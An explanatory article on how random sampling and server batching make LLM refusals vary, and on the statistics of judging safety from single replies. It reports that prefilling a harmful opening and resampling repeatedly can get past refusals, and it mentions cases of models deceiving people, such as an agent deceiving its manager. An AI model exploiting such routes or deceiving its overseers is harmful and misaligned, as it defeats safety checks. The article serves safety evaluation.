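# Single samples of nondeterministic model outputs as evidence about safety

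## Why does the same prompt get a refusal once and an answer the next time?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes a reply in small pieces and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same question tends to get differently worded answers. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the randomness also affects whether a model refuses. It may decline a request and then answer the identical request minutes later, even though nobody has changed the model.

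This variation complicates safety testing. Testers typically send a model a list of harmful requests, collect the replies, and have a grader (a person, a fixed rule or another model) label each reply as harmful or not. If replies to the same request vary, one reply per request is only a small piece of evidence about how the model behaves, and the tester has to work out how much to rely on it. The statistics are mostly those of coin-tossing, but they depend on how a model generates text.

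### From scores to a reply

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, break generation into a short loop. The model takes all the text so far, including the user's prompt, any hidden instructions from the operator and whatever part of the reply already exists. From this it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The scores can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

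p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the token whose stretch contains the number becomes the next piece of the reply. The model scores the vocabulary again with that token added to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-reply token or the reply reaches a length limit.

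Given the same text, a model computes the same scores for the possible next words each time, apart from small numerical differences that can matter even at temperature 0. Most of the variation comes from the random draw that picks each word. Computers normally make these draws with an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. With the same seed, model, text and settings, the algorithm repeats the same draws and the model writes the same reply. Commercial services promise less. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* offers only a "best effort" at repeating a result for a given seed, and marks the setting as deprecated. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page carries a similar warning about repeating results.

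Two other settings limit which tokens can be chosen. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.95, for example), discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The softmax formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually uses greedy decoding instead.

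### A model with two options

A toy model with only two possible next steps shows how these settings affect refusals. Suppose that, for some harmful request, refusing scores 4 and complying scores 0. At temperature T, the softmax then gives compliance a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4/T)).

| Setting | Probability of compliance | Roughly | With top-p = 0.95 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | never | no effect |
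| T = 0.5 | 0.03% | 1 reply in 3,000 | 0% |
| T = 1 | 1.8% | 1 reply in 56 | 0% |
| T = 2 | 11.9% | 1 reply in 8 | 11.9% |

The scores are identical in every row, so the change from never answering the request to answering it about once in eight tries comes entirely from how the software turns scores into a choice. The last column jumps because top-p works as a cut-off, here at 95%. At T = 1, refusal holds 98.2% of the probability, which exceeds the cut-off, so top-p removes compliance from the draw. At T = 2, refusal holds only 88.1%, so compliance stays in.

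Greedy decoding also hides how close the two scores are. If refusal scored 0.1 instead of 4, the model would still refuse every time under greedy decoding, but it would comply with 47.5% of requests at T = 1. A low temperature is not necessarily safe, because it pushes the model towards whichever option already has the higher score. If the two scores were swapped, so that compliance had the 4, greedy decoding would produce compliance every time, while T = 2 would produce a refusal in about one reply in eight.

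### Why the first words carry so much weight

A single unlikely token early in a reply often affects whether the model refuses, even when the reply runs to hundreds of tokens, because the opening tends to determine what follows. Once a reply has begun with an apology or a set of instructions, the model assigns high probability to text that continues in the same way.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much refusals depended on the first few tokens of a reply in models of that time. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its replies to start with a stock refusal phrase, that rate fell to between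 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They interpret these results to mean that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens and left later ones much as they were.

So the toy model is roughly right on many prompts. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports first-token probabilities for Llama 3 8B, a later model in the same family. After a harmful request, the average probability of "I", the usual first word of its refusals, was 0.95. After harmless requests, the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 0.26. The remaining 5% after harmful requests goes to other openings, some of which lead to a differently worded refusal, while others may not.

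Temperature affects this small remainder. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models on three sets of prompts, first with greedy decoding and then with sampling at T = 2. On prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of its sampled replies were coherent refusals. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal, depending on the model. Not all of these were safety failures, since the prompt sets included harmless questions that models should answer. T = 2 is also an unusually high setting. Still, as in the table, a model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding can give a fair number of non-refusals when sampled.

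Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before the reply that the user sees. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the outcome is already settled before that reasoning starts. They had each of four open models write five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five replies from each chain. They scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores varied much less among replies from the same chain than among all replies to the same prompt, so a good part of the variation arises during the reasoning.

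In one of the models, a small one trained on the outputs of a larger one, the first sentence of the reasoning could decide whether the model complied. On a prompt where the outcome had varied a lot, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, settled more gradually over the course of its reasoning. This part of the study used prompts selected for their large swings, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. In both kinds of model, a random draw early on, possibly in text that the user never sees, can decide whether the request gets a refusal.

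### The failure rate θ

If the reply to a prompt is random, "does the model refuse this?" has no yes-or-no answer in general. What does have a definite value is the failure rate, written θ: the probability that one reply to a given prompt, under stated settings, counts as harmful in the eyes of the grader. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the same quantity under the name "query-risk". In symbols,

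θ = P[h(x) = 1]

where x is a reply that the model generates at random for the prompt, and h is a grader that outputs 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A grader that mislabels replies shifts θ, which is a problem in its own right.

θ is the sum of the probabilities of every harmful reply, but there are too many possible replies to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. Testers therefore have to estimate θ by generating replies and counting the harmful ones.

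θ is also not quite the compliance probability of the toy model. A reply that starts off cooperatively may trail into a warning, or give an answer too vague to hurt anyone. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that half of the compliant openings at T = 1 end in a harmful reply and none of the refusals do. Then θ is half of 1.8%, or 0.9%. Studies that count non-refusals and studies that count harmful replies are measuring different rates, even with the same model and the same prompts.

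The failure rate θ depends on the prompt, the model and its settings together, so a model has no single failure rate. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The settings include temperature and top-p, as well as any hidden instructions, remembered conversations and retrieved documents that a product adds to the user's prompt. θ rises with temperature in the table, but it doesn't always do so. In tests of four open models, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found the lowest share of fully compliant replies at the highest temperature tried, T = 1. Larsen suggests that the replies at that temperature may simply have been less coherent.

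Once the prompt, model and settings are fixed, each new reply is like a toss of a weighted coin that lands on "harmful" with probability θ. Most statistics for repeated sampling start from this assumption, which holds only if the replies are independent and θ stays the same. A tester who reuses one seed gets, at best, copies of a single reply and learns nothing from the repeats. Asking again within the same conversation changes the prompt, because it now includes the first refusal. A company may also replace the model behind a chatbot between two attempts, which can change θ.

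### The one-shot test

A one-shot test draws one reply per prompt and treats it as the model's behaviour. Larsen writes that widely used collections of harmful requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench, typically work this way, and that the practice assumes either that a model always responds alike or that one sample represents it well. The assumption holds for a prompt with θ equal to 0 or 1. For any value in between, the test records "safe" or "unsafe" when the true value is a fraction. If every compliant reply to the toy request at T = 1 counts as harmful, about 55 testers out of 56 would record a refusal and the other would record a failure. Neither result would show that the rate of harmful replies is 1.8%.

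Testing each prompt once gives better evidence about a long list of prompts than about any single one. The share of harmful replies is a fair estimate of the average probability of a harmful reply across the list, at the settings the tester used. It does not show which prompts are risky, or whether a few fail every time or many fail occasionally.

Testers often cannot change those settings. Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's model page, *Claude Fable 5*, says that temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quoted an error message with much the same restriction for a GPT-5 model. Testers cannot request greedy decoding from such models and have to measure θ at the setting the company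 has chosen.

Members of the public usually know even less. Someone testing a new chatbot on its release day types in a few worrying requests, gets one reply to each, and posts the results as proof that the model is safe or unsafe. They do not know the temperature, top-p value or hidden instructions, and may not know whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

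## Does setting the temperature to zero make a safety test repeatable?

At temperature 0 a model decodes greedily, with no random draw, so sending the same prompt twice should produce the same reply. In practice the replies often differ, both on commercial services and on open models that testers run themselves with standard software. Usually the two replies start with the same text and then diverge. Occasionally only one of them is a refusal.

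### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding the 8 to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real models keep more digits, so the same rounding differences appear further to the right of the decimal point. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

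Rounding alone does not explain why replies vary, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way each time. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argue that this is mostly not why language models' replies vary, although it is a common explanation. The calculations that produce a model's scores almost never depend on which core finishes first, and a GPU that repeats one large matrix multiplication gets exactly the same answer each time.

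They trace the variation to batching instead. A server handles several customers' requests together because this is much faster than taking them one by one, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several cores to keep them busy, then combine the subtotals, whereas in a large batch each core can do a whole sum by itself. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the scores. The text of other customers' requests does not leak into the reply, but the number of requests affects the arithmetic, and no customer can see or control that number.

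Like batch size, hardware can affect replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that replies differed when the number of GPUs or the GPU version changed.

Most of these small changes don't affect which token is chosen, because the top token is well ahead of the runner-up. But when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digits can swap them. The model then continues from a different text, so its later scores differ by much more than a rounding error. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The replies split further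 after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

The remedy is to make the order of the additions independent of the batch size. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they always divide a sum the same way. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

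### How often batching changes a refusal

Rounding differences that change how a model names Feynman's birthplace don't affect safety, but they can when the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer are nearly tied. In the toy model of the previous section, refusing scored 4 and complying scored 0, so no rounding error could change the outcome. If the scores were 4.00001 and 4.00000, the batch size might determine whether the model refuses. Reasoning models have more places for this to happen, because a rounding difference early in the reasoning can change the rest of it.

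*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how often batching changes a safety label. Kadadekar ran each prompt under two or more batch conditions, always at temperature 0, and compared the labels. Decoding at temperature 0 involves no random draw, so any change in the label should come from how the server handled the request. Alongside the harmful requests, Kadadekar ran ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as controls, to check whether refusals are especially fragile or batching slightly changes all kinds of answers.

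In a test of three small open models with 31,410 graded replies, the safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and the labels on ordinary questions in 0.14%. Much of the apparent safety problem came from the grading. Kadadekar checked 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the automatic grader had mislabeled one of the refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one or two changed labels in a test of 1,000 prompts. This figure is approximate because only one person did the checking.

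Kadadekar then extended the comparison to 15 models. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and safety labels no longer changed more often than other labels. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching caused any change in the wording of its replies. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. These counts come from the same kind of automatic grading that had overcounted before, so the true rates may well be lower.

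In a further test, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, though the test could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 replies that changed direction, 28 moved towards compliance. This is the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models, but it is based on few cases, so it is unclear whether batching makes models more or less likely to refuse.

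The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Kadadekar, who took 55 cases whose labels had changed in the three small models and reran them with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. Under its standard settings, 22 changed label. With batch-invariant kernels switched on, none did, and the wording stayed the same too. The test covered one version of the software on one type of chip, and it does not show how very large models or randomly sampled replies would behave.

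The rates are low, and for most tests at temperature 0 they matter less than the choice of prompts. But Larsen also recorded changed decisions on harmful requests at temperature 0, though more at temperature 1. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that models acting as graders still gave inconsistent verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items under forced greedy decoding.

A change between runs at temperature 0 is also evidence about the prompt. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models as safety graders, points out that when numerical noise switches a grader's vote, the grader must have scored the two options almost equally. The same reasoning applies to refusals. If the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer are almost equally likely, and together have most of the probability, sampling at temperature 1 will pick each about half the time. A prompt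 whose label changes once in a hundred greedy runs could therefore get an answer far more often than that from a product that samples.

### What a seed can fix

A seed repeats the random draws but does not fix the scores, so the problem with batches remains. Suppose the model refuses if the random number is below 0.60000 and complies otherwise, and the seed produces 0.60003. The model complies. On a busier server, the boundary might move to 0.60005, and the same number would then produce a refusal. The chance of this at any one token is tiny, but a long reply contains thousands of tokens, and one different token is enough to change the rest of the reply. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, warns that allowing longer replies generally makes them less repeatable.

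OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes the system fingerprint, a code that comes with each reply and changes when the company alters the set-up behind the model. OpenAI says this may happen a few times a year. If two replies carry different fingerprints, the tester has reason to expect differences. Matching fingerprints are less informative, because Microsoft calls some variation "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

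Seeds are also becoming harder to use. A developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* couldn't find a way to set one in OpenAI's newer Responses API.

Testers who run an open model themselves can use software that keeps the scores constant between runs. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode for this, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar one for SGLang, another program for running models. The same seed then produces the same reply, so a tester can draw 100 replies at temperature 1 using 100 recorded seeds, and someone else with the same set-up can reproduce all 100. A test can therefore be repeatable without a temperature of zero, at least where the tester controls the machine.

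### Providers are removing the temperature setting

Temperature 0 is no longer an option on many of the newest commercial models. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the temperature setting. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, and later models from all three of the largest providers have similar restrictions. The table draws on Anthropic's current guides, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

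| Model | What happens to a temperature setting | What the tester can still set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic tells developers to omit it; some values cause an error | Effort (five levels) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The service ignores it | Effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI tells developers to remove it | Reasoning effort, but not "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI tells developers to remove it unless reasoning effort is "none" | Reasoning effort, including "none" |
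| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google has deprecated it and tells developers to remove it | Thinking level (low, medium, high) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google's servers ignore it | Thinking level (low, medium, high) |

Models that ignore the temperature setting are more troublesome for a tester than models that return an error, because an error shows that something is wrong. When a service accepts a temperature of 0 but ignores it, the tester gets ordinary random replies and may report them as greedy. An old test script can run this way for months without anyone noticing.

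Some OpenAI models still accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off, but turning reasoning off is a poor way around the restriction. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so a test at temperature zero with no reasoning measures a configuration that many users never see. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google Cloud suggests controlling determinism with the thinking level or a fixed reply format. A fixed format can make replies easier to grade, but it doesn't determine whether the model will refuse.

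The remaining settings can also affect the results, and their defaults differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a tester who compares the two without setting the effort level changes the amount of reasoning as well as the model. On a hosted service, the tester can control the exact model name, the effort level, the prompt and its accompanying instructions, the maximum length and the number of replies. The provider may change the rest, so it also helps to save the date and any fingerprint.

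### Greedy and sampled replies answer different questions

Even a perfectly repeatable greedy run is limited evidence about safety, because most users of a product get randomly sampled replies, and the greedy reply is only one of the many the model could give them.

The reply a model gives at temperature zero need not be its most probable one, because greedy decoding picks the most probable next token without looking ahead. For example, one opening might have a probability of 60% and lead to ten equally likely replies, while another has a probability of 40% and nearly always leads to the same reply. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a reply with a 6% chance, even though the reply that usually follows the second opening has a chance of almost 40%.

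Testing at temperature zero can make a safety test's count of failures far too low or far too high. If 1,000 harmful requests all behaved like the toy request at temperature 1, with its 1.8% chance of compliance, and every compliant reply counted as harmful, a greedy test would find no failures, however often the tester repeated it. A test that drew one random reply to each request would find about 18. If each request instead had a 60% chance of a harmful reply, the greedy test would find 1,000 failures and the random one about 600.

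How often numerical noise changes a greedy reply on a hosted service depends largely on how busy the server is, so a failure rate measured on such a service partly reflects other customers' traffic. It might differ at a quieter time of day.

Greedy runs are still useful for debugging and regression tests. They need only one reply per prompt, and with batch-invariant kernels, any difference between two runs has a cause that the tester can look for. Developers can use them to find out which line of a hidden instruction leads to a strange answer, or rerun a fixed list of prompts after each change to check that nothing has broken. If 30 prompts out of 1,000 switch from refusal to compliance after an update, the developers know that the update caused the switch and which prompts to examine. Kadadekar's experiments also depend on greedy decoding, since random draws would have hidden the small effect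 of batching.

This kind of regression test can miss large changes in risk, because an update could raise a request's chance of a harmful reply from 0.1% to 40% and leave the greedy reply as the same refusal. Developers with access to the model's scores can catch some of these cases by checking how far ahead the refusal is. Outside testers usually don't have that access. For example, OpenAI tells developers to remove both the temperature setting and the setting that returns token probabilities when GPT-6 models are reasoning.

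Being unable to set the temperature matters fairly little to a tester who wants to know what users will get, because the provider's own setting is the right one to test. It does make before-and-after comparisons harder. If a prompt that got a refusal last week gets a harmful reply today, the tester has to work out whether the model has changed or the difference is due to chance.

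## What does one refusal or one harmful reply show?

A refusal last week and a harmful reply today can easily come from an unchanged model. If the failure rate θ is 50%, one pair of replies in four will follow that pattern, and at 10% about one pair in eleven will. To judge such a pair, a tester first needs to know how much evidence each reply provides on its own. The calculations below assume that the tester drew the reply at random and that the grader labelled it correctly.

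### Which failure rates fit a single reply

An exact 95% confidence interval excludes only the failure rates θ at which the observed result, or a more extreme one, would have less than a 2.5% chance. The chance of a refusal is 1 − θ, which drops below 2.5% once θ passes 97.5%, so after one refusal the interval runs from 0 to 97.5%. The chance of a harmful reply is θ, so after one harmful reply the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

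Every rate from 2.5% to 97.5% lies in both intervals. A failure rate of one in twenty is consistent with either result, and so is a rate of nineteen in twenty. One harmful reply disproves the claim that the model never gives one, and one refusal disproves the claim that it always complies, but neither establishes the failure rate.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that a prompt the model handles properly 60% of the time will probably pass a single test, as will one it handles properly 99% of the time. A single failure can also mislead. They had GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, attempt 15 household tasks in a text simulation. The model failed four of them in a single greedy run, but when they sampled 15 attempts per task, it completed two of those four at least 10 times each.

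A few extra replies add little evidence, because a prompt with a 10% failure rate still gets three refusals in a row 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 replies per prompt at each temperature, in which a small open model from Google gave harmful replies at every temperature tested. It concludes that three or fewer samples per prompt cannot establish that a model is free of failures.

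### Weighing one rate against another

A wide interval doesn't make a single reply worthless. A tester who has two particular rates in mind can compare how well each one predicted the result, by dividing the probability of the result under one rate by its probability under the other. This is the likelihood ratio. For θ = 50% against θ = 1%:

One refusal: 0.99 / 0.50 = 1.98, in favour of the 1% rate

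One harmful reply: 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, in favour of the 50% rate

The ratio multiplies the tester's starting odds. If those odds are even, a refusal makes the lower rate about 66% likely, while a harmful reply makes the higher rate about 98% likely. If the tester had good reason to think only one prompt in 100 had the 50% rate, a harmful reply would raise the probability of that rate from 1% to about 34%. It would take six refusals to outweigh one harmful reply.

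The harmful reply is stronger evidence than a refusal because it would be surprising at one of the two failure rates being compared, while a refusal would not be surprising at either. This does not depend on the reply's content. If the prompt failed either 99% or 50% of the time, a refusal would be the stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of 50.

When the two rates are close together, one reply is weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, mostly compares rates that differ by a factor of two, because safety reports often claim to have halved a harm. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful reply shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 2, and one refusal shifts them towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.0005. Kaur also calculates the evidence from a test of 520 prompts that produces one harmful reply and 519 refusals.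 This result favours 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of about 1.5, but it favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 7, because a 1% rate would have produced about five harmful replies. The weight of a harmful reply therefore depends on how many refusals came with it.

### Attempts that nobody reports

The factor of 50 holds only if the tester drew one reply and would have reported it whether or not it was harmful. If the tester was instead prepared to try up to 50 times and publish only a harmful reply, the probability of getting one is practically 100% at θ = 50% and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, at θ = 1%. The ratio falls from 50 to about 2.5, which makes the published reply only slightly stronger evidence than a single refusal is in the other direction.

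| What the reader learns | Probability at θ = 50% | Probability at θ = 1% | Ratio in favour of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reply drawn was harmful | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| The first harmful reply came on attempt 3 | 12.5% | 0.98% | 12.8 |
| The first harmful reply came on attempt 7 | 0.78% | 0.94% | 0.83 |
| At least one of up to 50 attempts was harmful | nearly 100% | 39.5% | 2.5 |
| The tester kept going until one was harmful | 100% | 100% | 1 |

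A full report of the same 50 attempts would be far more useful. Getting 49 refusals and one harmful reply would be overwhelming evidence for the 1% rate over the 50% rate, which would produce about 25 harmful replies on average.

Testers often stop at the first harmful reply, which makes sense when they are looking for problems to fix. As long as they report the number of attempts, the ratio is the same whether they planned seven attempts or stopped at the seventh because it produced a harmful reply. If they leave the number out, only the last row of the table applies. Repeated attempts will eventually produce a harmful reply from any prompt whose θ is above zero, after 100 attempts on average if θ is 1%, so the reader cannot tell from the reply alone whether θ is 50%, 1% or 0.001%.

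If a tester stops at the first harmful reply, the estimated rate can be misleading even when the tester reports the number of attempts. The obvious estimate is one divided by that number. At a true rate of 1%, it averages about 4.7% over many such testers, because a few stop after one or two attempts and report 100% or 50%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that the usual guarantee for confidence intervals applies to a number of queries fixed in advance and may fail when the results determine when to stop. They use confidence sequences instead, which are wider but remain valid whenever the tester stops.

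Counting attempts is harder when a person adapts each one to the last. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often the whole campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustrative figures, if a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If it succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, a success multiplies those odds by only about 1.06.

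Selection can also happen when every tester is honest. Suppose 10,000 people each try the same prompt once and θ is 0.1%. About ten will get a harmful reply and some of those will post a screenshot, while the other 9,990 have nothing interesting to post. If θ were 10%, there would be about 1,000 harmful replies, but someone scrolling through a feed would see one or two screenshots in either case. Many prompts can produce a harmful reply when sent repeatedly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without rewording. On manual inspection, about 42% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

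*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that research on whether AI systems scheme against their users repeats habits from 1970s research on ape language, including selective reporting. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took it as evidence of language without working out how often a chimp that signed all day would produce such a phrase by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimp and counted the signs. One of the paper's AI examples is the often-repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the transcript is not public. They recommend that anyone who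 publishes a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

### What earlier knowledge adds

The likelihood ratio compares two rates that the tester picked beforehand, while a Bayesian analysis considers all possible rates. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with each reply. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and an average of a / (a + b). Each harmful reply adds 1 to a, and each refusal adds 1 to b, so the prior carries roughly as much weight as a + b replies.

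Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates between 0 and 100% are equally plausible. Kher and colleagues use it when they know little about the outcome. For refusals they prefer Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 100%, because they expect a model to refuse a given request almost always or almost never.

A tester could also fit a prior to results from earlier models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses data from 159 harmful requests, each attempted 10,000 times with the wording randomly altered every time. With one of its two graders, the fitted distribution was Beta(0.37, 2.14) for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Beta(0.81, 14.31) for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average failure rate under each prior, before and after a single reply.

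| Prior | Before the test | After one refusal | After one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Fitted to GPT-4.1 mini | 14.7% | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| Fitted to Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% |

With so little data, the answer depends mostly on the prior. The flat prior is very pessimistic about a model trained to refuse, because it gives only a 1% chance to failure rates below 1%. Even after one refusal, it implies that a third of further replies will be harmful. The Llama prior carries as much weight as about 15 replies, so one more reply hardly changes it unless that reply is harmful.

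A fitted prior assumes that the new prompt and the new model resemble the old ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* warns that its fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one testing procedure. Changing only the grader lowers the average for Llama from 5.4% to 3.2%. The Beta shape, also an assumption, passed a statistical check in 9 of 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. The other three seemed to have too many requests that failed almost always or almost never.

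Several methods for testing capabilities also reuse earlier models' results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, cautions that the benefit may shrink when a new model is very different from the old ones. Hsu and Shekhar, and before them *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), use old results to choose informative questions, but their intervals remain valid, though wider, when those results predict the new ones badly. This safeguard needs many new answers, so a tester with only one reply has almost nothing with which to correct a poorly chosen prior.

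### When one reply is enough

People who publish single harmful replies can reasonably say that they never meant to measure a rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise many published attack statistics but accept that testers can use an attack as an "existence proof", to reveal unexpected problems without counting anything. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study that describes its single example, a simulated stock trader that deceived its manager, in the same terms.

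A single harmful reply is strong evidence against an absolute claim. If a company states that its filter blocks every request for a certain kind of content, one counterexample disproves the claim, however many attempts it took. A single harmful reply can also be strong evidence on the question Kaur considers, which is whether a model can produce a particular harmful output at all. If a tester reproduces the output with a procedure that gives false alarms 1% of the time, the result shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards "it can". Refusals, however many, barely shift the odds the other way, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would refuse nearly as often as one that can't.

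Someone has to check the reply, though, because each new attempt gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate who reads 100 genuine refusals has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested 50 requests, and a grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on every one, while manual inspection found that about 42% succeeded.

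One reply can also be enough when a single occurrence is itself the harm. If an AI agent wipes a company's records or a chatbot gives out someone's home address, the harm is done whatever the failure rate. The potential for such harm can also justify acting on weak evidence. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are below 1/L, where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from a needless delay. Suppose L is 100, and the tester starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a dangerous request has a 50% failure rate rather than an acceptable 1%. These odds are below the limit of 1 to 100, so the model can be released. One harmful reply on a single attempt raises the odds to 1 to 20, so the developer should hold the release even though the lower rate is still much more likely. If the harmful reply was the one hit from up to 50 attempts, the odds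 rise only to about 1 to 400, and the release can go ahead.

One harmful reply can refute the claim that a model never gives one, but it can't support a claim about frequency, such as that the model "readily" gives dangerous advice or is less safe than a competitor. "Never" is false of almost every model, because sampling gives any harmful reply a chance above zero unless a cut-off such as top-p removes it. Refuting "never" therefore doesn't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one or show how much harm to expect. Over 10 million requests, a failure rate of one in a million means about ten harmful replies, and a rate of 1% means about 100,000.

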